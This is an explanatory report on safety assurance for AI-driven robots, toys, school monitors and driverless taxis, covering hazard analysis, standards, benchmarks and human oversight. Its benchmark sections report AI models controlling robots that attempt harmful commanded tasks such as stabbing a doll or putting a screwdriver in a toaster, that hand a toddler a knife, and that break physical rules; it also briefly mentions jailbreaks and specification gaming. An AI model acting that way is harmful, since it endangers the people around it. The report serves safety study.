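# Safety Assurance for AI Systems in Homes, Schools, Vehicles and Workplaces

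## What safety assurance means and what everyday settings change

Safety assurance is the analysis, testing, evidence and checking that people use to justify a claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have practised it for decades on aircraft, cars and factory robots. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because machines that run on AI are moving into homes, schools, streets and shared workplaces, where most of the people nearby have had no training and many never chose to deal with a machine. Much of this is embodied AI, which is based on machine learning and senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a household robot or a driverless car. Some of these machines, such as talking toys, barely move, but what they say can still harm a child.

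### The basic terms

*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) opens with an order to a robot: "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." Suppose the robot works in a family home and a toddler is playing in the next room.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Here, the hazard is a tub of scalding water behind an open door, and the harm is the burn. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and a harm that is unlikely in any one use can still happen often across many homes. Suppose the robot runs the water too hot once in 1,000 baths, and in one of every 50 of those baths a child reaches in before an adult notices. That makes one scald in 50,000 baths. Across 10,000 homes that each run one bath a day, a child would be scalded every five days on average.

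Safety means that the remaining risk is low enough to accept, though people can disagree about who should decide that. Security is protection against someone who intends harm, such as an intruder who takes control of the robot over the internet and opens the hot tap. Safety assurance for the bath might include test runs with a thermometer, an analysis of what happens when the temperature sensor fails, a valve that limits the water temperature whatever the robot does, and records from homes after the robot is sold. A maker can combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the robot is acceptably safe for this use.

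Safety and security overlap more than their definitions suggest. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of embodied AI safety, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. An attacker's laser and a stray reflection can both make the sensor detect the same nonexistent obstacle, and the vehicle may brake hard in either case. They therefore define safety broadly, as a system's ability to stay controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned with human intent under faults, attacks, unusual surroundings and model errors. These properties are useful to measure, but a robot could score well on all of them and still scald a toddler by running the very hot bath a parent wanted, if nobody had considered the child. The older definition, based on harm and acceptable risk, is therefore better for judging a product.

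### Sensing, deciding and acting

These systems run in a loop. Sensors take readings, software selects an action, motors carry it out, and the sensors then measure the result. For example, when someone asks a robot to run a bath, its microphone picks up the request, its cameras locate the tap, its software selects a movement, and its hand turns the tap. As the water rises, the cameras take the next picture.

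Feng and colleagues divide the machinery behind the loop into four layers: the sensors and motors; the operating software that passes messages between components; the algorithms that perceive and decide; and the remote servers from which developers train models and send out updates. The learned model runs in the algorithm layer, and how much of the loop it covers depends on the design. In some robots it only labels what the camera picks up, and hand-written rules plan the movement. Vision-language-action models cover much more. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes them as treating control as next-token prediction, producing the next piece of movement from images and words much as a chatbot produces the next piece of a sentence. Such a robot may have no line of code that gives the temperature of a "toasty" bath, so an inspector would have to find it out by testing.

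Mistakes can also do more harm when an AI system acts on the physical world. If a chatbot misinterprets "toasty", the user can ignore the bad sentence, but a robot that makes the same mistake may have filled the tub before anyone notices. Feng and colleagues point out that the same perception model can be harmless on a screen and hazardous once it drives motors, because physical motion can amplify an error before anything corrects it. Filters that check text for harmful language do not help much here, since the order for the bath contains none.

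A talking toy has the same loop, but with a speaker instead of a motor. School monitoring software acts less directly, by alerting a member of staff, who then takes action concerning a pupil.

### Four systems at the end of 2026

The home humanoid is the newest AI system to reach everyday settings. NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000 outright or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that it would reach American homes at the end of the year and would at first depend on human operators. By late October it was on sale but still controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, was impressed by the hands, which have touch sensing and force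 control, but thought the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Owners will therefore have little experience of NEO by the new year, however many are delivered, and much of it will be with a robot that a person is steering remotely. That experience will give an assessor little evidence of how the learned model behaves on its own.

Talking toys and school monitoring tools are already ordinary commercial products. The toys use language models to hold open-ended conversations with children. The monitoring tools scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices and flag signs of trouble, such as a mention of self-harm.

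Driverless taxis have the longest public record. Alphabet's Waymo was operating in 15 US cities in October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to the regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

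Logistics robots already move pallets around warehouses, and Rachman and colleagues expect much near-term physical AI to take forms less human than the humanoid. Humanoids get most of the publicity. Rachman and colleagues report about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and project about 82,000 for 2026, but shipped robots may not be in use. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment newsletter's analysis from Nexithon Technologies, cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but only the low thousands were actually working. Most of the others were for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which sells humanoids for workplaces, listed on Nasdaq in November with nine committed facilities, one customer-confirmed deployment, and three robots at its flagship customer. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was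 $174,362. Evidence about how safely humanoids share a workplace floor therefore comes almost entirely from a very small number of machines.

### What the factory fence took care of

Most robots in use today are of an older kind. Rachman and colleagues count around 5 million industrial robots, the largest share of them in China, and describe the typical one as a single-purpose unit that repeatedly sprays cars or assembles circuit boards. Traditionally, such a robot stands in a fenced cell that keeps people out, and opening the gate stops the machine. Only trained adults go in. The robot repeats one programmed job among objects whose positions engineers have measured, and when someone changes the program, someone else can check the cell before production restarts.

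Safety engineers could lean on all of that. Outside the cell they mostly cannot, though the four settings differ in how much they lose.

| Assumption | Home humanoid | Talking toy or school monitoring tool | Driverless taxi | Mobile workplace robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained users | Fails: family, guests, small children | Fails for children; school staff may have some training | Fails: passengers, pedestrians, other drivers | Holds in part: staff have training, visitors may not |
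| A fixed task | Fails: whatever someone asks for | Fails: open talk, or anything a pupil writes | Holds in part: always driving, in endless variety | Holds in part: a few jobs that change with the work |
| A known place | Fails: every home differs, and people move things | Fails: any room, any subject | Holds in part: a chosen service area, with changing traffic | Holds in part: a known building full of moving people and goods |
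| Unchanging software | Fails: remote updates | Fails: the maker can change the model on its servers | Fails: updates across the fleet | Usually fails: remote updates |
| A supervisor at hand | Fails, unless an operator is connected | Often fails: no adult in the room | Fails in the car; remote staff can advise | Holds in part: a supervisor on shift, often busy elsewhere |

Even the entries marked "in part" can change. A driverless taxi company keeps some control over where its cars operate by defining their operational design domain, the conditions in which they are meant to work. But Hubbard notes that the area in Waymo's California filing grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 tracts in 18 counties within one quarter, although this is the area the company reports on and does not show where rides took place. People still supervise the cars, but less closely. In the same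 quarter, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, about four times per 100 rides. These staff are not in the car and may be dealing with it for the first time.

Removing the fence around a robot also changes the consequences of its errors. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which means it makes 100 mistakes a day. In a fenced factory cell, most of those mistakes would spoil a part or halt the line, but in a bathroom or on a hospital ward, some would happen within reach of a person.

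### Three stages of robot safety

Feng and colleagues describe the history of robot safety as three stages, each of which added a concern without removing the earlier ones.

Functional safety developed alongside industrial robots and deals with broken parts and software faults. Engineers list the ways a machine could fail, then assign each protective function a Safety Integrity Level, a grade for how dependably it has to work. The main standards are IEC 61508 and ISO 10218. In the bath example, the functional safety problem is a broken temperature sensor.

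Collaborative robots changed physical safety because they work beside people without a fence. Contact is now normal, and the aim is to keep it from injuring anyone, partly through the limits on force and pressure in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. In a home bathroom, for example, a robot's arm could pin a toddler against the tub.

Behavioural safety, the most recent stage, concerns harm from a machine's own decisions when every part is working. It has the fewest settled rules. Self-driving cars prompted it, and robots that run on large models have made it pressing. For example, a robot asked for a "toasty" bath might fill the tub with dangerously hot water because its model interpreted the word that way, even though its sensor reads correctly and its arm touches nobody. Other examples are jailbreaks, in which a user words a request to get past a model's safeguards, and specification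 gaming, in which a system satisfies its goal as written without achieving the intended purpose. Standards such as UL 4600 and ISO 21448 address parts of the problem.

The sequence explains why a certificate from an earlier stage can be valid and still not cover the bath. It fits the talking toy less well, because a toy's harmful answer is more like the content of a language model without a body than like a collision, and Feng and colleagues exclude such content from their survey.

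Perlo and colleagues consider a broader range of risks, which they divide into four categories. Physical risks include deliberate harm, for instance through a jailbroken robot, and accidents, such as a humanoid putting a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Informational risks include the spread of false information and loss of privacy; a robot that moves from room to room can gather far more than a fixed microphone. Economic risks include lost jobs and the concentration of wealth and power among those who own the machines. Social risks include discrimination, unclear liability, lack of transparency and unhealthy attachment to a machine, and much of the psychological harm a toy could do belongs in this category. The list includes both existing and projected risks and does not rank them by frequency. Safety assurance for a single product cannot cover them all. A manufacturer can test whether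 a toy encourages a lonely child to avoid friends, but testing one robot cannot show how a million of them would affect wages.

### New field or ordinary robotics?

Feng and colleagues argue that embodied AI safety should be its own field, because combining robots with language models creates problems that neither robot safety nor language model safety can handle alone. These problems are instructions that are harmless as language but dangerous as movement, actions that nobody can undo, and components that are safe separately but unsafe together.

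Perlo and colleagues are more deflationary. They call embodied AI an evolution of traditional robotics and the term itself "partly a marketing technique". Researchers have studied robot safety for decades, they note, and already have mathematical tools for it. One of these is the control barrier function, and the bath shows how far it goes. Let *T* be the water temperature and *T*<sub>max</sub> the highest temperature allowed. Define *h* = *T*<sub>max</sub> − *T*, so that the water is safe as long as *h* is zero or more. The controller may then use only commands that satisfy

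d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*, which is the same as d*T*/d*t* ≤ *α*(*T*<sub>max</sub> − *T*),

where *α* is a positive constant. The closer the water gets to the limit, the more slowly it may warm, and at the limit it may not warm at all. If the sensor is accurate and the tap responds as the equations assume, the water never passes *T*<sub>max</sub>, whatever the learned model proposes.

That guarantee is real, and it is not new. But someone has to choose *T*<sub>max</sub>, and the right value is lower for a toddler than for a healthy adult. If the robot sets the limit for whoever is about to get in, a learned model has to recognise that person, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that recognition. The rule "Do not leave the tub full while a small child is about" is even harder to write as an inequality. The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Feng and colleagues keep the older methods as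 a foundation, and Perlo and colleagues accept that current regulation is poorly suited to highly autonomous, continually learning machines. In practice, the cases differ in whether engineers can state a hazard in terms that a simple device can measure. Where they can, older tools may provide most of the assurance.

Force limits, mileage records and certificates all rest on assumptions about the users, the task, the place, the software and the supervision. The age of a method therefore matters less than whether its assumptions hold in the particular home, classroom, street or warehouse.

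## Hazards that depend on context

An action can be safe in one place and dangerous in another even though no part of the machine has broken. A warehouse robot can safely leave a pallet against a wall, but a pallet left in front of a fire exit could trap people. A talking toy that dares a child to hold their breath is harmless in the living room but dangerous in the bath. A car should normally keep to its side of a double yellow line, but it may have to cross the line to avoid a hazard, as Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodied AI in Action*, a white paper on a panel discussion at a car-engineering congress.

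Google DeepMind's robotics team calls this side of the problem semantic safety. Its technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the commonsense constraints of human surroundings as innumerable and "long-tail", meaning that each one rarely matters. An inspector who examines only the hardware will not find these hazards, because they depend on whether an action suits its surroundings.

### A bath for an older person

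Rachman and colleagues set their example of a "nice and toasty" bath in a care home in 2036, where humanoid robots carry coffee, make beds and fetch water for pills. Suppose the resident who asks for the bath is 84 and has nerve damage in her feet from diabetes.

1. The robot's language model turns her words into a plan: put in the plug, run the taps, tell her when the bath is ready, help her in.
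2. The plan needs a temperature. Most people who write about toasty baths are healthy adults, and the model settles on 48 °C.
3. The taps run and the thermometer correctly reads 48 °C. A healthy adult who dipped a hand in would pull it out and add cold water.
4. The robot announces that the bath is ready. The resident steps in and feels little, because her feet no longer warn her of heat. Her skin is thin and burns faster than a younger person's, and she is slow to climb out.

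The robot's log would show a completed task. The thermometer was accurate, the taps worked and the arm held the resident steadily. A 30-year-old resident would have turned on the cold tap when the water felt too hot.

Hot water can be dangerous even when it isn't hot enough to burn. It widens the blood vessels and lowers blood pressure, so a resident who takes blood-pressure tablets could faint when she stands up.

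### Where a list of hazards runs out

In classical hazard analysis, engineers list possible failures, rate each one and assign it a protection. For example, they fit a second thermometer in case the first reads low, an overflow drain in case the tap sticks open, and locking brakes in case the arm loses power while it supports someone.

A good analyst also lists hazards of normal use, and hot water would be near the top. The protection might be a valve that keeps bath water at or below 44 °C. That one entry covers the diabetic resident, the toddler and anyone else who might be scalded, including people the analyst never thought of.

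Other hazards are harder to list in advance because they depend on the circumstances. A bath can be dangerous if a visitor has left a hairdryer plugged in beside the tub, if the resident took a sleeping pill an hour ago, if she has dementia and has already had a bath, if bath oil has made the floor slippery, or if a second resident has wandered in. An analyst can add each of these to the list, but they also combine. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the person, the room and the time of day give 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, or 1,048,576, and thirty give more than a billion. Most of the combinations are harmless and many can be covered by the same protection, but nobody knows beforehand which few are dangerous and still uncovered.

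Li and colleagues report that the panel thought it infeasible to list every scenario in advance. The panellists still wanted to keep hazard analysis and extend it to cover how learned systems differ from older machines: they depend on their training data, behave probabilistically, and can drift in performance over time.

### Known and unknown scenarios

Carmakers faced this problem before robot makers did. Their functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It does not cover a camera dazzled by low sun, or a braking system that works as specified when the specification overlooked people on scooters, because neither has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, addresses such cases. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from weaknesses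 in the design specification or the system's performance. It also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee.

The standard divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The bath scenarios divide as follows.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A resident who feels heat normally tests the water and adds cold | A resident with numb feet steps into water at 48 °C |
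| Unknown | A bath seat that the robot has never encountered turns out to cause no trouble | Steam fogs the camera just as the resident slides under the water |

The entries in the bottom row are only illustrations, since writing a scenario down makes it known. Developers look for triggering conditions, the features of a scenario that expose a weakness, such as steam or the word "toasty". For known hazardous scenarios, they change the design, restrict the use or warn the user, and then check that the measure worked. They search for unknown ones using road trials, simulations and reports from vehicles in use. They aim to make the remaining risk acceptably small. Nobody can show that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain, and deciding how much testing is enough is a hard statistical problem.

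Most of this reasoning applies to a home robot, but its hazards are harder to find. A company can test its cars on the streets where they will later carry passengers, but a robot maker cannot test in every customer's bathroom. Its own test bathroom won't include everything found in real ones, such as a hairdryer that a visitor has brought.

A care-home nurse could describe many of the scenarios unknown to developers in an afternoon, and hospital injury reports could reveal more. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US National Electronic Injury Surveillance System collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from a sample of roughly 100 hospitals. Asking carers and reading such reports is an easy way to find hazards that people already encounter. It will not reveal mistakes that only a robot would make, because hospitals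 have not yet treated anyone injured by them.

### Why a home is hard to bound

A company can also shrink the problem by narrowing the machine's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. A driverless taxi's domain might include certain mapped streets and speeds and exclude snow. Such a limit protects people only if the company can state each condition, the machine can detect when one no longer holds, and the machine can then stop without causing harm. Driverless taxis meet these requirements fairly well because they can check their position against a map, their sensors can detect heavy snow, and they can usually pull over.

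The operating domain of a bathing robot, meaning the conditions it is designed to work in, is hard to define because the conditions that matter most concern people and loose objects. These change by the hour without anyone telling the robot. "Bathrooms with a temperature-limiting valve" is a good condition, because an installer can check it once. "Residents who can sit up unaided" is worse, because the same woman may manage it in the morning and not after a sleeping pill. "No electrical appliance near the tub" stops being true whenever a visitor plugs in a hairdryer there. Stopping is also hard, because a robot that detects a problem while lowering a wet resident into the tub cannot simply let go.

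A school playground has a clear boundary, but the activity inside it is hard to define. At break time a delivery robot might meet 200 children, several ball games with no fixed pitch, and a boy who climbs on its back for a dare. The school could allow the robot out only during lessons. That limit would be clear and probably sensible, but it would work by keeping people away from the robot, much as a factory fence does. A home robot that helps people into the bath could not be limited this way, because it has to work close to them.

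Some household machines hardly need a defined operating domain. A robot vacuum cleaner is so light and slow that it would do little damage in most unexpected situations in a living room. Safety is harder to assure when a machine is stronger and its owner may ask it to do a wider variety of jobs.

### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure of control rather than starting from broken parts. Analysts use it mainly to identify which commands would be unsafe and in what circumstances.

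The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the bath, one loss is injury to the resident, and the hazards include contact with water that is too hot for her and being alone in the water when she cannot hold herself up.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. Here a care manager sets rules for the robot, the robot's model commands the taps and arms, and the thermometer, cameras and resident's voice supply feedback. Because the diagram includes people, a missing line shows that a nurse is never told about the bath.

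Then the analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How the command could be unsafe | Run the hot water | Support the resident as she gets in |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does not give it | The bath is cold and she becomes chilled | She steps over the rim alone and falls |
| The robot gives it in the wrong circumstances | She is already in the tub | She has refused help and struggles on a wet floor |
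| The timing or order is wrong | Hot water runs before cold while she is reaching in | The support begins after she has lifted a foot |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The water passes the temperature that is safe for her | The arm lets go before she has sat down |

All of these unsafe commands can occur even when every part is working. In the last step, the analysts ask why the robot might give each one. Often its internal model of the situation is wrong. The robot may have classed the resident as an adult who likes warm water because its software never reads the care plan, which contains the nurse's note about her numb feet. Or the thermometer may hang beside the cold tap, where its reading is accurate only for that corner of the tub.

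The analysts can turn the results into rules. The robot must not run hot water while someone is in the tub. It must not invite the resident in until it has stirred the water and measured a temperature below the limit in her care plan. If the plan has no limit, the robot must ask a carer. An engineer can test each rule and could assign some to a separate runtime monitor.

An STPA analysis will include the visitor's hairdryer only if an analyst thinks of it, and it does not estimate how often any of these errors will occur. The rules also work only if the robot can reliably tell when someone is in the tub, so the next step is to measure how well AI models recognise hazards.

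### Testing whether models notice hazards

*IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, places 388 safety risks in 161 household scenarios inside a physics simulator. Sixteen AI models each controlled a simulated robot, using camera images and an instruction to choose one step at a time from 18 ready-made skills, such as opening a cupboard or placing one object on another. The scoring covers the order of events as well as the final scene. For example, the robot must wipe a stained plate before putting an apple on it, because wiping the plate afterwards would leave the apple contaminated even though the scene looks clean. About a quarter of the risks require a precaution before the risky step, and the rest require an action afterwards, such as turning off the stove.

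The table gives percentages for seven of the models. The models had only a general reminder to consider hazards in the first three columns of figures, and the exact safety conditions in the last.

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it safely | Took the precautions needed beforehand | Completed it safely when given the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 33.8 | 16.7 | 67.5 |
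| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 42.5 | 30.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.5 | 33.8 | 21.9 | 65.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 66.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.4 | 32.3 | 18.3 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5 | 27.3 | 19.4 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.5 | 22.5 | 11.8 | 15.0 |

The stronger models could act safely when someone named the hazards, but they mostly failed to notice hazards on their own. Asking them to list the risks before planning helped less than naming the hazards for them. Across all the models, it raised the share of safety conditions met by an average of 9.3 percentage points but lowered task completion by 9.4 points. GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks (53.8%) but the same number safely, so the drop was entirely in unsafe completions.

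These scores need careful interpretation. In the simulator, only the robot's actions change the scene, a limitation that Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody walks in, reaches for the tap or climbs into the bath too early. The model also uses ready-made skills, so the scores don't measure whether it could control a real hand. And because the risks derive from a fixed set of 30 safety principles, even a perfect score would show only that a model catches the kinds of hazards that someone had already listed.

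Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks draw on real accidents. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, built from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes. Jindal and colleagues followed it with ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts.

The first part consists of 319 written scenarios, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each named the likely injury more than 90% of the time. Judging how a proposed action would change the risk was harder, and the best model scored 74%.

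The second part uses 287 AI-generated videos of five to ten seconds. GPT-5 scored 40% lower at recognising risks on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27% lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by less. The models also had to give the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.75 seconds of the human answer on average.

The third part has 164 images, each with a rule about the robot's body, such as the maximum weight it can lift. The models were asked to point to objects that the rule allowed, and they broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

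The models did much worse on video and images than on text, and the video and image results are the better guide to how robots would behave because robots work from cameras. To get reliable answers, Jindal and colleagues removed cases on which their human raters disagreed, which makes the benchmark easier than a home in one respect. The removed cases may well include many where the danger depends on facts outside the picture. The raters judged only 6 of the 319 written scenarios to involve no injury, so a model that raised the alarm at everything would lose few points on the text. It would lose more on the videos, most of which show no realistic injury.

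The newest version is ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* in July. It tests whether the model that plans a robot's work and assigns its movements refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Asking for help is what the robot should do about "toasty". The announcement gives no scores and refers readers to a separate safety report.

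*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that DeepMind's current planning model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model identified important moments in videos, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. But it was right only 57.4% of the time when judging which fifth of a task a video had reached, which is a concern for a robot monitoring a tub as it fills.

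Tests from other groups in 2026 also find that robots can complete a task without doing it safely. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SafeVLA-Bench, in which Fan and colleagues wrote safety rules as logical formulas and checked them at every moment of a simulated run. For example, a robot might put a coffee pot on the burner but knock into something on the way. Control models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks behaved unsafely in 18–28% of runs. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule. Some of these violations may be minor, since one broken rule is enough to count.

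Simulated collisions also do no physical damage. The same survey mentions researchers who had a leading general-purpose model control a real robot's hand directly, and stopped the tests after unsafe movements damaged the hardware. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on sharp simulated images will fail if the real robot's camera has a lower resolution.

### Would better reasoning be enough?

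A natural objection is that these are failures of intelligence, and AI models are quickly becoming more intelligent. IS-Bench tested models that came well before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On this view, a model that reasons well enough will work out, as a good nurse would, that an 84-year-old with diabetes may not feel the heat, and no special safety method will be needed.

Some of the evidence supports this. In ASIMOV-2.0, large models generally scored higher than small ones from the same company. Every model broke fewer rules when it had more time to reason before answering, and the small models improved most. DeepMind's newer planning model also scores higher than its predecessor. The 2025 scores are probably not a permanent limit.

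But general ability has not been enough so far. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) cites ASIMOV-2.0 as proof that understanding physical safety does not emerge from scale alone and requires targeted training. This slightly overstates the data, which show that scale helps. The case for targeted training is still strong. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 examples of images paired with physical rules, which then broke fewer rules than any of the leading general models, even when those had extra time to reason. For the GPT models, reasoning beyond a medium level did not reliably help.

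The most direct evidence on current models is *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026), which tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in the written tests but did much worse when controlling the robot, where they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of what would happen in homes. But the comparison suggests that the models had the relevant knowledge and did not apply it to what the cameras showed. Better perception might fix much of this problem, but higher scores on written reasoning tests would be poor evidence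 of a fix.

Models can also carry out instructions that are themselves dangerous. In a test called RoboHarm, the research group Robocurve put GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a robotics model, MolmoAct2, in control of real two-armed robots and asked them to do five hazardous tasks. According to *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026), the models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reports that the tasks included stabbing a baby doll and putting a screwdriver in a toaster, and that the testers used no tricks to get past the models' safeguards. Attempting the doll task is easier to excuse than attempting the toaster task, because stabbing a doll hurts nobody and a model may have recognised that it was a doll.

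Another obstacle is that a robot often has to react within a second, sometimes without an internet connection, which favours small models that run on the machine. On the written ASIMOV-2.0 scenarios, GPT-5 mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury. Extra reasoning time narrows such gaps, but the robot may not have that time when a resident starts to slip. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, DeepMind combines semantic safeguards, which depend on the model's reasoning, with physical and operational ones. It also warns that its models' ability to stop work when a person comes near is not a guaranteed, safety-rated system.

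Some facts also cannot be learned by reasoning. A nurse knows about the resident's numb feet because she read the chart or a colleague told her. A robot with perfect judgement and no access to that chart could suspect that an 84-year-old might have poor sensation, but it could not know that this one does. It would have to choose a cautious temperature for everyone, or ask someone who knows the resident.

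## When people are expected to catch the machine's errors

A robot that checks with a carer before running a bath depends on the carer's answer to be safe. Many AI products rely on people in this way. A driver watches the road while the car steers itself, a remote worker answers a question from a stopped driverless taxi, and a school official reviews an alert before anyone calls the police. These people can catch mistakes that the software misses, but they tend to be worst at it when the software is nearly always right.

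### Why people watch reliable machines badly

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial one step a second and to report the rare jumps of two steps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

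As a machine proves reliable, people trust it more and check it less, a tendency called automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), using a simplified flight simulator. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for engine faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. They caught 82% of these faults when the system's reliability changed every ten minutes, but only 33% when it stayed constant. Volunteers whose only task was to watch for faults did well in both conditions. Complacency is therefore a particular danger for people with other work to do, such as a parent cooking dinner while a robot watches a child in the bath.

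A more reliable machine may improve safety less than its error rate suggests. Suppose a household robot makes 100 dangerous mistakes a year and its wary owner catches 90 of them, so 10 get through. If a better model makes only 20 but the owner has relaxed and catches half, 10 still get through.

Even someone who responds to a warning needs time to work out what is going on. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people take back control of a simulated car at 70 mph. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and at that speed a car covers about 800 metres in the longer time. There was no emergency, so the drivers had no reason to hurry, but the results show how much the delay varies from one driver to another.

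In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a paid safety driver sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the collision.

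Carmakers now use driver monitoring to keep people attentive. Some systems measure the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, and others track the eyes with a camera. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards in 14 partly automated driving systems and gave 11 its lowest grade. That year it also reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Over more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They learned to respond quickly, but they also learned when to expect the warnings and did other things in between.

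Drivers can also fail to prevent a crash while watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues put 76 drivers on a test track in cars that drove themselves almost perfectly, then had them encounter a stationary car or a large bag in their lane. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. They apparently expected the car to deal with it, and a camera that checks where a driver is looking can't detect that expectation.

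Driverless taxi companies avoid much of this problem by using remote assistance instead of having someone monitor the driving constantly. The vehicle contacts a person elsewhere only when the software's confidence is low, and that person gives it information or advice but does not steer it. The person doesn't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, but has to assess each situation without having seen what led up to it.

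### A school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes a failure of remote assistance that occurred in view of a bus's cameras on 12 January 2026.

1. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights flashed and its two stop arms swung out. The road had two through lanes in each direction, no central divider and a 35 mph limit. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.
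2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

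A Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo initially did better than the other five, and would have stayed within the law if it had waited. Waymo's cars already had the update meant to stop this behaviour. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that regulators are now reviewing whether the update was adequate.

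The NTSB has not said why the agent answered wrongly. It later added a similar incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

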